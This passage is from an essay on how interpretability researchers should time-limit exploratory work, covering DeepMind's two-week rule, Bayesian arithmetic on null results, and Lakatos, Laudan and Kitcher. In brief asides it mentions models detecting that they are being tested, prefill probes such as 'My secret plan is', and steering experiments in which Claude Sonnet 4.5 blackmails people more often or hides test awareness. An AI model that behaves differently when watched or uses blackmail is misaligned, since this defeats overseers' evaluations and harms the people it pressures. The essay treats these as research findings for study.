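4. If they want to continue without one, extend the exploration for another fixed period, but only once.
5. If that fails too, stop and try a different approach or a different problem.

The team's examples of good settings include models that reason at length, real cases of deception, and the question of whether models have goals. The team leaves out toy models, very small language models and models deliberately trained to have a flaw, because their quirks may not carry over to leading systems. One commenter disagreed about the deliberately flawed models, arguing that future models may detect that they are being tested, so a method that works on today's unsuspecting models might fail later. For example, researchers can write the opening of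 a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. To see whether this method will keep working, they could train a model to know about it. The team accepted deliberately flawed models for testing one narrow expectation, but doubted that exploring them freely would lead to discoveries that hold elsewhere. The commenter largely agreed about free exploration.

The team lets researchers choose the check after they have an insight. This still constrains them if they choose it before seeing its result. The requirement to avoid interpretability terms is stricter. The team considers "This latent represents evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation makes the model blackmail people more often". A reader can check the second claim without accepting anything about latents, which matters because the field hasn't agreed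 on what a feature is.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, which the team supervised, shows how the rule should work. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, measuring how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They therefore guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at timing it. To check this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only controlled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

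### What two blank weeks show

Nanda defends the two-week limit by saying that most research directions aren't fruitful, so people need something that helps them "fail fast". But two weeks without a result are evidence of failure only if a good direction would probably have produced one by then.

Suppose a direction has a 30% chance of being real, meaning that there is something to find. Let p be that chance, and let q be the chance that a real direction shows signs within two weeks. For now, assume that a false direction never does. After two blank weeks, the chance that the direction is real falls to

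p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If q is 50%, this is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If q is 10%, it is 0.27/0.97, or about 28%. The table extends the calculation to later periods, assuming q stays the same.

| | Chance it is real, if q is 50% | Chance of signs in the next two weeks | Chance it is real, if q is 10% | Chance of signs in the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 15% | 30% | 3% |
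| After two blank weeks | 18% | 9% | 28% | 2.8% |
| After four blank weeks | 10% | 5% | 26% | 2.6% |

A time limit is therefore informative only where success would show early. In the slow direction, it would take about 26 weeks without progress for the chance to fall to 10%. Researchers who quit a slow direction after two weeks have learned almost nothing about it, because it had only a 3% chance of progress in that time. The direction is still nearly as worthwhile as when they started, so if they think that chance is too low, they shouldn't have started.

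The same numbers can justify a single extension. Suppose another direction is as valuable as the fast one and has the same chances, but takes two weeks to set up. Switching would then give a 15% chance of signs for four weeks' work, or 3.75% a week. After two weeks without signs, staying gives 4.4% a week, so the researchers should stay. After four, it gives 2.4%, so they should switch. With no set-up time, they should switch after the first two weeks. The right number of extensions depends on how long switching takes, so one is only a reasonable default.

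Faraday's search for induction shows that a null result can be uninformative. In November 1825, he passed a battery's current through one wire, looked for a current in another wire beside it, and found none. Induction occurs only while a current is changing, so watching a steady current for longer would not have helped. He needed a different experiment, which he found in 1831. The DeepMind team's rule allows for this by letting researchers keep a hard problem and try a new approach to it every two weeks.

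Researchers could estimate q before they begin. When the US Navy searched for the lost submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, its analysts estimated the chance that the wreck was in each square of the sea, and the chance that a search there would find it if it was, which depended on the depth. An interpretability team could likewise write down how soon it would expect to see something if its idea were right. It should allow for bugs and clumsy first attempts, since, as Leo Gao of OpenAI notes in *leogao's shortform*, a good idea can take many tries before it works.

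False directions can also look promising, so the rule includes a check. If a false direction looks promising within two weeks 20% of the time, and a real one 50% of the time, a promising result raises the chance that a direction is real from 30% to only 52%. Suppose the researchers then test a prediction that would succeed 80% of the time if the direction were real and 10% of the time otherwise. Success would be stronger evidence than the promising result, and would raise the chance to about 90%.

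### A longer search at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with looser limits. It explores first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey is wary of focusing too much on such tasks.

Christina Lu led the team's study of the "Assistant" character, which took a month or two to produce anything definite. The researchers then noticed that the direction in which their data varied most seemed to be an "assistant vector". With a two-week limit and one two-week extension, they might have stopped before finding it.

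The evaluation-awareness work shows another danger of choosing a task early. Several steering vectors stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail. If the researchers had only wanted the model to stop mentioning tests, they could have stopped at any of these. If they had tried to maximise misbehaviour, they might have chosen a vector that made the model behave worse for an unrelated reason. They had to keep exploring to understand why the vectors had different effects.

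The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team is justified in relaxing the rule because it has early access to new models and good judgement about which threads to follow. In the example above, these advantages amount to a higher starting chance that a direction is real. If that chance is 60% and q is 50%, two weeks without signs lower it to 43%. The next two weeks then have a 21% chance of producing signs, which is better than the 15% for an ordinary new direction.

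The two-month search that found an assistant vector is weak evidence for longer time limits. It is a single success, and people are much less likely to write about searches that find nothing. A fair comparison would need a record of every project each team started and the time spent on each.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

A more basic objection is that great discoveries come from people who don't plan for impact. The commenter who made this point, citing Newton and Darwin, is evidently the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He objected to asking for a "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work will lead to a good outcome, because almost nobody could have given one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He also thought that considering only plans expected to work within ten years would give researchers a sense of scarcity.

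In later comments, Ngo contrasted engineering approaches to making models safer with scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more scientific work, and thought ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering approaches, defined broadly enough to include much academic science. He argued that people who think these approaches can make AI safer should therefore generally prefer them.

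Ngo's objection is stronger against choosing a setting by its expected impact than against checking results. Darwin didn't need to know what evolution would be good for, but he spent years checking the idea against barnacles, pigeons and seeds. Newton's career also supports limits on exploration, because the same curiosity that led him to mechanics kept him working on alchemy for decades with almost no results. A list of great discoveries leaves out the years that equally curious people spent on ideas that failed.

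The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection, saying that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning that a few enormous successes could account for most of its value, and that strict time limits might prevent some of them. Suppose 100 short projects are each worth 5 units, while 99 of 100 long projects are worth nothing and the last is worth 1,000. The long projects are worth twice as much in total, even though a typical one is worth nothing. The team also offers a softer version of its rule, in which researchers check in after two weeks and may consciously decide to continue if they still have ideas or see progress.

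*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the DeepMind post by comparing pragmatic interpretability to the work of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 were making lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses of Murano glass for a telescope and showed Venice's senators ships some fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to follow their curiosity in the same way and ask what thinking is.

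A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he hoped to learn something about whether the Earth moves round the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the text. Another reader added that Galileo was curious partly because the telescope could finally give definite answers. He also got results quickly. He first saw Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and had counted all four within a week, well within a two-week limit. The story is a good argument against demanding a use in advance, but it doesn't justify exploring for months without a result.

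### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Other important ideas took far longer to produce results. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Tycho Brahe looked for this shift later that century and didn't find it. His instruments were accurate to about 60 arcseconds, and the shift Friedrich Bessel measured in 1838 was about 0.3 arcseconds. In terms of the earlier example, q was close to zero for Tycho, and no reasonable time limit would have lasted until Bessel's measurement.

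The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a standard that would protect young ideas from early failures without protecting them forever. He applied it to research programmes, which are series of theories with a common core. When a prediction fails, researchers change something outside the core. The programme is progressive if the change also leads to new predictions, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. But Lakatos didn't say how to measure degeneration or how much of it should end a programme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out. He also insisted that a degenerating programme can sometimes recover.

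Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that scientists cannot use Lakatos's standard to decide when to quit unless it includes a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But any time limit is open to the original complaint about hasty judgement: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

The argument is strong against any rule for permanently rejecting an idea, but weaker against DeepMind's rule, which is about how researchers spend their time. Researchers can reasonably stop a project if they think something else is a better use of the next two weeks. They don't have to show that the idea is wrong, and somebody can return to it when better instruments arrive. Feyerabend would still be right that nothing about networks makes two weeks the correct limit.

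Lakatos offers a warning sign that researchers can use while the work is under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes Lakatos's criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised new sub-problems, and solving these raised more, until Carnap was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought a programme was degenerating when it solved less interesting problems, and in the extreme case only problems it had created itself. He did not object to changing problems if the new one was more interesting.

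Some SAE research in 2024 went into fixing problems that SAEs had themselves created. Researchers designed new SAEs to correct underestimated latent strengths and to reduce feature absorption. But SAEs also turned out to be useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, which is an interesting problem in itself. By Lakatos's standard, the programme was degenerating as a route to a complete list of features, but less clearly so as a way of making discoveries.

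### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos's standard tends to treat as one. *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) argues that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, but pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. If an old tradition has solved 200 problems but only one in the past five years, and a new one has solved ten in that time, a scientist can reasonably rely on the old tradition while working on the new one.

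On this view, a researcher can pursue SAEs without accepting that their latents are the network's real units, and can stop working on SAE design without rejecting superposition. Distinguishing pursuit from acceptance also makes disagreements about ambitious interpretability easier to state, because people who agree that complete understanding is unlikely may still disagree about whether to pursue it.

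Laudan's rule requires counting problems, though, and it can be unclear what counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of planetary motion, which could be one problem or eight. SAEs raised the same difficulty in 2024. If each improvement in reconstruction counts as a solved problem, SAE research was making rapid progress and deserved more researchers. If only practical tasks count, it had solved very few problems. So people who disagreed about what SAEs were for would also have disagreed about whether to assign more researchers to them.

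A new tradition also has little record for calculating a rate of progress. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule for pursuit, paying particular attention to cognitive science, then a young field with disputed prospects. Interpretability is in a similar position, and a few good or bad months can greatly change its apparent rate.

### Dividing the work

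Another drawback of Laudan's rule is that if all scientists followed it, they would all pursue the same tradition. In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community often does better when its members divide their labour between rival approaches, including ones that most of them think less likely to work.

Suppose ten teams are trying to solve one problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30% chance, independently of A. If an approach is workable, each team using it has a 30% chance of success. A team that chooses alone will prefer A, which gives it an 18% chance instead of 9%. If all ten do so, the chance that somebody succeeds is

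0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58%

If seven teams use A and three use B, the chance rises to 64%, the highest for any split. Three more teams would add little to A, because the first seven will probably have succeeded already unless A is unworkable.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can help produce such a split. If all ten teams work on A and there is one prize for success, each has about a 5.8% chance of winning. A team that moves to B has a 9% chance of solving the problem, and a 6.4% chance of winning if a coin toss decides the prize when both approaches succeed, so even a team that cares only about the prize has a reason to move.

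The DeepMind team's advice depends on a similar judgement about who is working on what. The team recommends that the next researcher do pragmatic work partly because it thinks too many others prefer basic science. A researcher who accepts this reasoning but thinks nearly everyone has already moved to practical tasks could go back to exploring.

### Project, method or field?

A short time limit makes most sense for a single project, because the researchers can start another the next day, and stopping by mistake does the field little harm if somebody else is working on a similar idea. One commenter proposed letting researchers continue without a proxy task if they can explain why one should be hard to find and why they expect more work to be worthwhile anyway. The DeepMind team found this exception reasonable but demanding. It would suit slow directions, since it requires an argument rather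 than early results.

Giving up on a method requires evidence from many projects. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of being sound, and each project has a 50% chance of showing that it is sound if it is. Five independent failures lower the chance that the method is sound to about 1%. But if all five projects use the same trained SAEs, and there is a 20% chance that the SAEs are bad enough to make every project fail, the chance falls only to about 9%. The decision to cut back on SAE research rested on partly connected failures like these. Before giving up on a method, researchers should repeat at least one important test with tools that somebody else built.

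Methods can also recover, as Lakatos would expect. In 2026, for example, researchers returned to neurons with better tools for describing them. A group that stops using a method can make such a return easier by publishing its failures and keeping its data and code available.

Applying one time limit to a whole field would be a mistake. If every team stopped after four weeks, nobody would find a result that takes three months of continuous work, even if stopping made sense for each team. A field needs groups with different limits, and funders can arrange this by giving a few groups several years and expecting quick results from others. They would first need to know how researchers currently divide their time. The DeepMind team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and a survey of what interpretability researchers are working on would help answer that.
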